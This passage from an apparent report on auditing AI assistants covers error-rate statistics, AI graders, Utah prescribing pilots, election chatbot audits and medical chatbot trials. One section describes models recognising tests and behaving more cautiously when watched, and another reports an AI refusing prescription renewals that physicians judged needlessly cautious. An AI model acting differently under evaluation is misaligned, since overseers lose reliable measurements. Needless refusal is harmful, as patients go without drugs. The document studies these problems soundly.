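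Some users opt out of logging, delete their conversations or use a mode that stores nothing. If this removes 20% of conversations, and 4% of the remainder contain an error, the error rate for all conversations could be from 3.2% (if none of the missing ones contain an error) to 23.2% (if all of them do). Neither extreme is plausible. If the missing conversations had twice the error rate of the others, the overall rate would be 4.8%.

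A larger sample doesn't narrow that range, because evaluators would still draw it from the same 80%. The missing conversations probably differ from the logged ones, since people have more reason to switch off logging when they ask about an HIV test or a debt than when they ask about tomatoes. Wrong advice on HIV or debt can also do more damage.

A company could ask a random selection of these users for permission to review one conversation, although those who agree may differ from those who refuse. If its privacy terms allow, it could also have software mark each conversation as it happens and keep only the topic and the mark. At a minimum, it can publish the share of conversations its error rate leaves out.

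### When reviewers find no errors

Reviewers who look only for severe errors will often find none. The usual formula then gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which is obviously wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean reviews, the upper bound is 0.1%. FarmerChat has had 16 million interactions, so a clean review of 3,000 of them would still allow for up to 16,000 severe errors, though there may be far fewer or none. A single severe error among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, or about 25,000 errors across all 16 million interactions.

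These bounds assume that reviewers recognise every severe error they see. If they recognise only half, the bound after a review that finds none doubles to 6 ÷ n.

Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 reviews that find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or roughly 15 years for one full-time reviewer, and the bound would still allow for 160 severe errors in 16 million interactions. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find very rare errors. Adobe also has its own experts ask the assistant difficult questions, with a leaderboard to keep them interested. Their results can't be turned into an error rate for ordinary users, but they may uncover a fault that thousands of random reviews would miss.

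### Utah's prescribing pilots

The 3 ÷ n rule is useful for judging a pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilot began on 5 October 2026, and the company Nolla Health offers it to adults with mild to moderate cases. They fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the AI chooses from a set of preapproved topical treatments.

In the Utah pilot, physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, review prescriptions after they go out for patients up to about the 500th, and then check only a sample. Published accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a sample in the last stage. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's plan for a 10% sample each month,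 plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the middle stage covers the next 500 or so patients, which would end it at about the 600th.

If the first 100 cases contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. It falls to 0.6% after 500 cases without errors and 0.5% after 600. An error rate of 3% might be acceptable if the result is a cream that fails to clear someone's spots, but it would be far too high if the result is a serious reaction.

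ABC News reports that to move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be from about 89% to 98%. If the AI's prescriptions caused a serious reaction in 1% of patients, there would be a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing none in the first 100.

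The sampling stage adds evidence slowly. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample is 100 cases, so a month with no errors in the sample would only put an upper bound of 3% on the error rate. The first two stages last at least 12 weeks, which leaves about nine months of the one-year pilot. Nine such months would lower the bound to about 0.3%, provided the company doesn't change the system in the meantime.

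Nolla Health also has evidence from before the launch. Its chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If none of 10,000 cases had a severe error, the bound on the severe error rate would be 0.03%. But an agreement rate doesn't show how serious the disagreements were.

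Outside auditors may have trouble checking the AI's decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the company to share individual records with auditors vetted by the state, but only after removing anything that identifies the patient. A photograph of a face identifies the patient, and an auditor can't check a diagnosis of acne without seeing the skin. Cropping the images to small patches of skin might solve this.

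An earlier Utah pilot shows how much an agreement rate depends on who reviews which cases. In the pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10%. If they found no errors in the first 250, the upper bound on the error rate for that class would be 1.2%.

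Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

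The second review could only raise the figure, because no second physician rechecked the renewals that the first had approved. To measure agreement fairly, Doctronic would have to send a random sample of both approved and unapproved renewals to a second physician who doesn't know what the first decided. Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation between doctors, since the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

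The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of those decisions were too cautious. That is about 9% of all requests, more than the share in which a physician questioned a renewal. Excess caution is usually less dangerous, but a patient may go without a needed drug while waiting. About three months into the pilot, the company had rated the disagreements reported by then as minor to moderate risk at most, according to an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

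### Correcting an AI grader's mistakes

Because expert marking is slow, many evaluators have a language model mark the answers instead, as OpenAI does for HealthBench. An AI grader can mark millions of conversations, but its raw results are biased, and marking more of them doesn't remove the bias. Correcting it requires two figures:

- sensitivity = wrong answers that the grader flags ÷ all wrong answers
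- specificity = right answers that the grader passes ÷ all right answers

The flagged answers are a mixture of real errors and false alarms, so flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity). Solving for the true rate gives:

- true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader flags 12% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true error rate is 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or 9.3%. With a specificity of 0.90, it is 0.02 ÷ 0.70, or 2.9%. An increase of five percentage points in the share of good answers wrongly flagged therefore cuts the estimate by more than two thirds.

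*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which both humans and the grader mark. It notes that published evaluations typically give the grader's raw result without an interval, and its own intervals account for chance in both the calibration set and the main sample. The calibration set can easily be the larger source of uncertainty. If it contains 100 right answers and the grader passes 95, the true specificity could be from about 89% to 98%. In the example above, the corrected error rate could then be from about 1% to 13%, even if the grader had marked a million conversations. With 1,000 right answers in the calibration set, the range narrows to about 7.5–11%.

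The correction can also fail when evaluators compare two assistants, because a grader may be better at spotting one assistant's errors than the other's. It may favour answers from its own model family because they resemble what it would write, or miss their errors because it has learned the same errors. If both the assistant and the grader have learned that the dose of imidacloprid is 5 ml per litre, which is too high, the grader will mark that dose as correct.

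Suppose two assistants each get 10% of answers wrong, and the grader has a specificity of 0.95 for both. The grader catches 80% of the errors from another company's assistant but only 50% of the errors from an assistant related to the grader. It therefore flags 12.5% of the first assistant's answers and 9.5% of the related assistant's. If the evaluators calibrate the grader only on the other company's assistant and apply the same correction to both, they will estimate an error rate of 10% for that assistant and 6% for the related one, even though the true rates are equal.

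*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether the assistants share a calibration set and comparing the grader's quality on each assistant using a single measure, J. This is usually defined as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which would make J 0.75 for the other company's assistant and 0.45 for the relative. A clear difference like this is a strong warning against using one correction for both. Calibrating separately for each assistant fixes the problem but requires more human marking.

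### Why most flags are false when errors are rare

Even a good grader produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers contain a severe error, a grader with the same sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 flags 80 of them and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900 answers, which adds 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its 5,075 flags are correct. If 10% of answers were wrong instead, about 64% of the same grader's flags would be correct.

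A grader flagged 0.076% of Claude conversations for severe potential to distort beliefs, but some or all of these may be false positives. A grader with a specificity of 99.924% would flag that many even if there were no real cases, and this grader's rough agreement with humans doesn't show whether its specificity was higher.

Flags are still a good way to find errors. Reviewers who check all 5,075 flagged answers will find a severe error in about one of every 63, compared with one in 1,000 if they choose answers at random. They also need to check a random sample of the answers that the grader passed, to see what it missed. If they check 3,000 of those and find no severe errors, up to about 95 could remain among the other passed answers, so the total would be between about 80 and 175. Checking 8,075 answers chosen at random from the whole set would give a similar upper limit on the rate, but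 would find only about eight severe errors.

A panel of graders might reduce false alarms. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, describes a contract from the US drug and device regulator to develop such a panel for AI-written radiology reports, using 1 million examinations. If three graders each had a specificity of 0.95 and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would raise specificity to about 0.993. But language models learn from much the same text, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If they all wrongly flagged the same answers, the vote would not reduce false alarms.

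### Combining many AI marks with few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines an AI grader's marks on a large sample with human marks on a small one. The grader marks everything, people mark a random part of it, and the difference between the two on that part corrects the total:

- estimate = share the grader flags overall + (human error rate − share the grader flags) in the part that humans marked

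For example, an AI grader marks 100,000 conversations and flags 12%. Experts mark a random 1,000 of these and find errors in 90, while the grader flags 118 of the same 1,000. Both flag 72, only the grader flags 46, and only the experts flag 18. The estimated error rate is 12% + (9.0% − 11.8%) = 9.2%, with an interval of ±1.6 percentage points. The experts' marks alone would give 9.0% ± 1.8 percentage points, so the grader's marks on the other 99,000 conversations narrow the interval only slightly.

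A refinement called PPI++ narrows the interval by giving the grader less influence when its marks follow the experts' less closely. In this example, the best weight is about 0.58. The estimate becomes 9.0% + 0.58 × (12% − 11.8%), or 9.1%, and the interval shrinks to ±1.3 points. Experts working alone would have to mark about 1,800 conversations to get an interval this narrow. If the grader were useless, the weight would fall to about zero and the estimate would depend on the experts' marks, so using a bad grader wastes money without biasing the result.

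How much human work this saves depends on the grader. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* offers a discouraging case.

In that 2026 paper, GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, chose between pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on, and it matched 68% of their choices. Ignoring ties, random guessing would match about half. If people and the grader each prefer the first answer about half the time, adding any number of AI judgments with that level of agreement to 1,000 human votes gives an estimate no more precise than about 1,150 human votes would give. Voters' tastes vary, so a grader that checks doses against an expert rubric may well do better.

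The method works only if the human-marked conversations are a random sample of the same population, or if the evaluators know each conversation's chance of selection and weight it accordingly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions also assume evaluators choose cases without considering earlier results. A team breaks this assumption if it finds two bad answers about pesticides and then sends more pesticide questions to its experts. Newer versions allow for such choices, but it is simpler to leave the follow-up cases out of the estimate and use them only to find faults.

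## Testing with undercover users

Undercover users are trained testers who pose as ordinary users with a scripted problem. The people marking the result therefore know the user's supposed situation and what the right response would have been, whereas a reviewer who reads a stored conversation knows only what the user typed. Undercover testing also doesn't require access to a company's logs, which outsiders usually can't see.

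The method comes from health research, where the testers are called standardised patients. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) describes them as local people who present the same case to many practitioners without revealing that they are actors.

### How the method works in clinics

Researchers usually follow five steps:

1. They choose a few tracer conditions to stand for a wider range of care. *Using standardized patients to assess the quality of type 2 diabetes care* explains that diabetes is suitable because it has no obvious outward signs and a first visit is unlikely to involve invasive tests.
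2. With doctors' help, they write a script that covers the opening complaint, the patient's history and answers to the questions a practitioner might ask. They take the right response from clinical guidelines.
3. They recruit and train the actors. For a tuberculosis case in Senegal, described in *Can patients improve the quality of care they receive?*, researchers chose eight healthy but very slim men and trained them for two weeks. The men did not fake a cough.
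4. The actors visit clinics unannounced.
5. Soon after each visit, the actor records the questions, examinations, advice and drugs on a checklist, and the researchers score it against the guidelines.

Every practitioner sees the same case, so those whose usual patients are sicker are not at a disadvantage. The actors' checklists replace clinic records, which may be poor or missing. Practitioners who don't know someone is watching have no reason to be more careful than usual.

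The method doesn't work for every condition. An actor can't fake jaundice or a broken arm, and one visit can't show how well a doctor manages diabetes over ten years. Rare diseases are also a poor choice, since several patients with the same unusual complaint would make doctors suspicious. And because researchers choose the cases, the results don't give an error rate for all of a clinic's patients.

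Deceiving practitioners also raises an ethical problem. Researchers usually ask them to agree in principle to a visit without telling them when it will happen, according to *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*. The actors need protection too, so five women in an asthma study in China learned set phrases for refusing invasive procedures, according to *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*. Training and travel make the method expensive. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* lists cost and credibility as barriers in rural areas, where a stranger may stand out.

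### The gap between knowing and doing

Researchers can also interview the same practitioners about a hypothetical patient with the same symptoms. The know-do gap is the difference between what practitioners say they would do and what they do for the actor.

*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) measured this gap among 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, 80% of whom had no medical degree. The researchers interviewed all of them about a two-year-old with diarrhoea and another with pneumonia. Actors also visited all of them, presenting the diarrhoea case to 178 and the pneumonia case to 162. Each actor played a father who had left his sick child at home, so no child was examined or given a drug.

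The right treatment for the diarrhoea was oral rehydration salts, a cheap powder that prevents dehydration, and no unnecessary drugs. The severe pneumonia required antibiotics and a referral to hospital.

| Response | Interview | Undercover visit |
|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea: rehydration salts, with or without other drugs | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| Diarrhoea: potentially harmful drugs and no salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |
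| Diarrhoea: fully correct treatment | 3.5% | 0% |
| Pneumonia: antibiotics, with or without other drugs | 83.5% | 64.2% |
| Pneumonia: correct drugs | 8.8% | 13.0% |

The gap depends on the standard. For diarrhoea it is 55 percentage points if any use of the salts counts as correct, but only 3.5 points if the whole prescription has to be right, because hardly anyone gave a fully correct answer even in the interview.

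Mohanan and colleagues conclude that there was little gap for pneumonia, which is true of the correct drugs. But the share of practitioners who gave antibiotics was 19 points lower in the undercover visits than in the interviews, mainly because 21% of the visits ended without any treatment, compared with 5% of the interviews. Some of those practitioners may have sensibly sent the father to a hospital. The researchers had no data on referrals, so it isn't clear whether this part of the gap reflects worse care.

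Studies of tuberculosis found similar gaps. In *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, practitioners in Delhi managed the case according to standards far more often in interviews than with actors, and their use of chest X-rays or sputum tests differed by 62 percentage points. In China the difference was 47 points. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, village and township doctors managed 81% of cases correctly in interviews, 45 points more than with actors.

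Patients' demands are a common explanation for bad prescribing, but none of the actors in Bihar had asked for antibiotics, according to Duke University's *In Rural India, Children Receive Wrong Treatments for Deadly Ailments* (2015). What practitioners believe about patients' wishes may still matter. To test this, Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024), in *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, turned the undercover visit into a randomised experiment with more than 2,000 providers in 253 Indian towns. They varied three things:

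- **The patient's preference:** some actors said they wanted rehydration salts, some said they wanted antibiotics, and some expressed no preference.
- **The provider's profit:** some actors with no preference said they would buy the medicine elsewhere.
- **Supply:** providers in half of the towns received six weeks' worth of the salts.

Providers gave or prescribed the salts to 28% of actors who expressed no preference and 55% of those who asked for them. Giving providers extra supplies raised the rate by 7 percentage points, and removing the profit motive had no effect on average. Providers thought that only 18% of their patients wanted the salts, although patients in household surveys preferred them to any other treatment. Wagner and colleagues estimate that this misperception explains 42% of the failure to prescribe the salts, while lack of stock explains 6% and profit 5%. Nearly half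 of the failure remains unexplained, but the result suggests that more training in what to prescribe would achieve little.

### Writing a script for an AI service

Like a practitioner in an interview, an AI model may do better on exam questions than in actual use. The public product may run a smaller model for free users, answer without searching the web, or go along with a user's mistaken guess. A user may also leave out a fact that an exam question would have included.

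Suppose a tester plays the British parent who wants to give paracetamol syrup to a four-year-old. In the script, the parent has the stronger syrup for older children, and the child's grandmother gave a dose two hours ago. The tester types "how much paracetamol for 4 yr old" and mentions the strength or the earlier dose only if asked. An assistant that replies only "10 ml" has recommended about twice the right amount, at least two hours too early. To pass, the assistant must ask about both facts or give warnings clear enough to make the parent check them.

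The tester should answer any questions and continue until the assistant gives advice the parent could act on. The script should also specify what the parent doesn't know, so that different testers don't make up different answers.

The wording should come from real users, including their spelling mistakes and mixed languages. A professional translation of an English question is a poor substitute for what a Spanish speaker in Texas would type. Testers should use the public app from the users' location, on the free version if that is what most people have. Some should use accounts with a history, since an assistant may draw on earlier chats. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a research project on how answers differ between users, though the researchers think it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

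Testers need to run a script repeatedly because an assistant can answer the same question differently each time. If it gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the problem and 20 runs have an 88% chance. Testers who want to estimate an overall error rate, however, usually learn more from running 20 different scripts once each than from running one script 20 times.

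Wagner and colleagues' design is easy to adapt. Half of the testers could add "I was going to give 10 ml" to the parent's first message and keep everything else the same. The difference in error rates between the two groups would show how much a user's wrong guess affects the advice.

Testing AI with undercover users is much cheaper than sending undercover patients to clinics, and it takes no time away from real patients. But a service's terms may forbid fake accounts or automated questions, so independent testers may need legal protection or the company's consent in principle to being tested, as in health research.

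### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Several organisations tested chatbots on questions about the US elections of November 2026. The largest test, which the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned from the firm Dewey Digital, had some features of an undercover audit. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on 151,872 answers collected from seven AI products by late October. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The wording is therefore realistic for a search engine, but people often give a chatbot more detail about themselves.

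In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into mistakes such as missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. About a
third of Claude's answers were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic disputed whether the test reflected what Claude's users see. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model. The non-profit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface.

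In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five models through developer interfaces. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a majority of testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. The organisers noted in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) notes that Claude's app displays a banner on election questions, with a link to TurboVote, a non-partisan voter information service. Testing through a developer interface would miss this safeguard. A voter who follows the link may find the right deadline even if the answer gives the wrong one, so auditors should record everything on the screen and grade the answer separately.

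A paired test could settle most of the dispute. Suppose auditors put the same 200 questions to the developer interface and the public app on the same day, and markers grade the answers without knowing which interface produced them. Both answers are wrong for 50 questions, only the developer interface's answer is wrong for 20, and only the app's is wrong for 8. The error rates are 35% for the developer interface and 29% for the app, a difference of 6 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 1 to 11. Testing through the developer interface would then overstate the app's error rate, but the app would still have a serious problem.

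States United's tests of the public versions of ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries show what testing through a developer interface can miss. Around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the second round of tests, Google began to replace written summaries with lists of links for election questions. Spot checks suggested that other subjects still got summaries. States United had also set up a Google account with a history of browsing election-sceptic sites, to see whether that changed the answers. But all 79 of that account's results were lists of links, so States United couldn't separate the effect of the account from the effect of the new format.

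The change also affects how to read the best result in any of these tests, States United's finding of no factual errors among 402 responses in its second round. A list of links is unlikely to contain a wrong deadline. An answer without errors can also omit information voters need. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, compared six models in English and Spanish in ten states, using answers that the researchers had checked against official sources. They used developer interfaces for five of the models and asked each question once. In English, 71% of answers to ordinary voter questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Gardner found a different problem in Spanish: 32% of voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, against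 14% for the same questions in English. An audit in English alone would have missed both.

| Test | Date | Interface | Answers wrong or outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, round 1 | September–October 2025 | Public | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, round 2 | January–February 2026 | Public | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | Mostly developer | 12% |
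| Gardner | October 2026 | Disputed | 13.9% |

These figures don't show that chatbots got worse during 2026. States United mostly asked basic questions, such as when the election was. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent or pending rule changes, and more than half of their ordinary questions were specific to one state. The products also differed. Measuring a trend would require asking the same products equally difficult questions throughout the year.

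Comparisons between models within one test are safer, but small differences can still be due to chance. In the June test, 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. With 150 questions per model, that gap is too large to be luck. Sonnet, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 61% and 66%, and differences that small could be due to chance.

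A good set of questions about deadlines would cover only part of what voters ask. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most users wanted information, but for judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote. Scripts for those conversations would need a persona with stated priorities, and markers would have to check whether the assistant described the options accurately and left the choice to the voter.

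### Whether simulated users can replace people

Having people hold thousands of conversations is slow, so developers often use a language model to play the user. They give the simulated user facts about the persona and instructions on what to reveal, and it replies to the assistant's messages. This works well for repeating a test after every update, or for checking whether an assistant asks about the strength of a medicine.

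But simulated users are probably more careful than real ones. They tend to write clearly, read the whole reply and understand which details matter. A tired parent may misread "ml" as "mg", ignore a question or give up after a long first paragraph. In an Oxford study of people who asked chatbots about symptoms, tests with simulated patients failed to predict the problems that real participants had. Trained human testers share some of this weakness, because they know the script and want to complete it.

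A reasonable compromise is to show ordinary people the situation in pictures or plain words, have them type their own questions, and reuse those questions to open conversations that a simulated user continues. Evaluators should also run a random sample of the test conversations entirely with people. If the assistant fails 4% of simulated conversations and 12% of the matching human ones, the simulation is still useful for comparing versions of the assistant, as long as the gap stays stable, but the 4% should not be published as users' error rate.

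### When a model suspects a test

A standardised patient is useful only if the practitioner doesn't realise the patient is an actor. Researchers can ask practitioners afterwards whether they suspected anyone. Højmark and colleagues found that AI models sometimes recognise tests too.

A model that suspects it is being tested still can't provide a fact it has no way of finding. If a county changed its polling hours this morning and no web page mentions it, the model will be wrong in a test and in ordinary use. But a model that suspects a test may search more thoroughly or add warnings or follow-up questions, any of which can turn a fail into a pass. It may also refuse more often, which would make it look less helpful than it is. Auditors therefore can't assume that the true error rate is always higher than the measured one.

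Perfect spelling, a suspiciously complete set of facts or a dilemma with an obvious trap can reveal that a script is a test. Auditors can make the test harder to detect by using real users' wording and ordinary accounts. They can check whether this works by giving an assistant the same problem in two forms, one polished and one copied from a real user's messages. If the polished form gets safer advice, the model may have recognised the test, but the clearer wording may also have made the question easier to interpret.

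Where the company makes a model's reasoning available, auditors can also compare conversations in which the reasoning mentions a possible test with those in which it doesn't. The lack of a mention proves little, because signs of a test can affect a model's responses without appearing in its visible reasoning.

The best check is for reviewers to compare the audit's error rate with the rate in a random sample of real conversations about the same problem, which requires the company's help. If an assistant gets 2% of scripted dose questions wrong but 6% of real ones, either the scripts are too easy or the assistant treats them differently. Auditors would need to match the difficulty of the questions before concluding that the assistant recognized the test.

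A company can detect an audit even if its model doesn't, because thousands of identically worded questions from a few new accounts are easy to find in a log. Staff could then correct the answers to those questions without correcting the answers to similar ones. Auditors should spread their questions over many accounts, keep their scripts secret while in use, and replace them regularly. They can publish each retired script with the answers and marks so that the company and other researchers can check whether the marking was fair.

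## Whether people reach the right decision with the advice

An undercover test ends once the assistant has given its advice, but an ordinary user still has to decide what to do with it. Researchers can measure how well people do this by giving them a problem with a known answer and grading their decisions instead of the assistant's replies.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action. The five options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose an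 option for each and named the conditions that led them to choose it.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

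| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone: names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using them chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. The control group was better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success. For example, if a third of the AI users had named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

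The models are partly responsible for participants' wrong decisions about the course of action. Even if every participant had obtained and followed the answer the model gave on its own, only 56.3% of the decisions would have been right. For conditions, the models clearly had the knowledge, but it didn't reach participants' final answers. The scoring may exaggerate this gap between the models and the participants, because an answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that names more has more chances to be right.

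People who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend such models for medical questions, although their decisions were no better.

### Where the information was lost

In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message to the model gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

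A missing detail can change the advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes Bean's comment that "very small words make very big differences". Two participants with the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, which suggests bleeding around the brain, and GPT-4o advised going to the emergency room. It advised the other participant to rest in a dark room and take painkillers.

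A doctor would probably have asked how the headache began. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, doctors who had read the referral letter and asked about the patient's history reached the diagnosis that was finally accepted. An assistant could ask too, and people might not mind. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), laypeople valued a model that asked for context about their own health questions, even when the answer came several turns later.

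Participants also left out relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. The models mentioned at least one in roughly two thirds of conversations, but only about half as many final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

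In some of the 30 conversations, the models made it harder for people to reach the right decision. In two, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In another, it recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain. Participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one relied on the AI because it "seemed pretty confident".

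### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

For comparison, the researchers took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the matching scenario right. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did.

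An exam question gives the relevant symptoms in medical language and a choice of answers, so it doesn't test either of the points where information was lost in the trial. However, some comparisons are based on very few questions, with only six on tinnitus.

In 300 simulated conversations, GPT-4o played a patient without medical knowledge, read the scenario and asked one of the three models for help. It chose the right action in 57.3% of these conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, much better than the human participants did.

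The simulation mostly failed to identify the scenarios that people found difficult. When the simulated patient did 30 percentage points better at choosing an action in one scenario than in another, people did only about 6 to 10 points better. Simulated and human scores for naming conditions showed no visible relationship, although ten scenarios per model could be too few to reveal a moderate one.

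The simulated patients were also too consistent, with results that varied much less than the human participants'. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

### Newer models and trained users

The three models in the trial are long out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether users will benefit. Better models could help by asking about symptoms users haven't mentioned and by giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities, but only a test with people can show whether they do.

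Tests of more recent models have often had no human participants. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 17 scenarios. The models judged the urgency correctly in 63.6% of cases in an exam format and 70.1% when the message was written as a patient might write it. An exam format can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. But researchers decided what those messages contained, so the test doesn't measure the difference between what patients know and what they type.

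That gap may still matter with recent products. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* also describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, which recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of emergencies. When the message mentioned, as real patients' messages often do, that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the recommendation in borderline cases was far more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care.

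People with medical training seem to get much more out of the models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, while those without one did so in 32.4%. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students presumably knew which findings to mention and could tell a plausible diagnosis from an implausible one. But *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which combined the results of many studies, found that people working with AI did not always do better than the AI alone.

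### Measures of reliance

Reliance is how far advice changes what someone decides. It differs from trust, which is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. People may ignore an assistant they trust, or follow one they distrust because they have nothing better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) explains that reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

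Measuring this requires three pieces of information: what the person would have decided before the advice, what the advice was, and what the person decided afterwards. If the decision is a number, the usual measure is:

- weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

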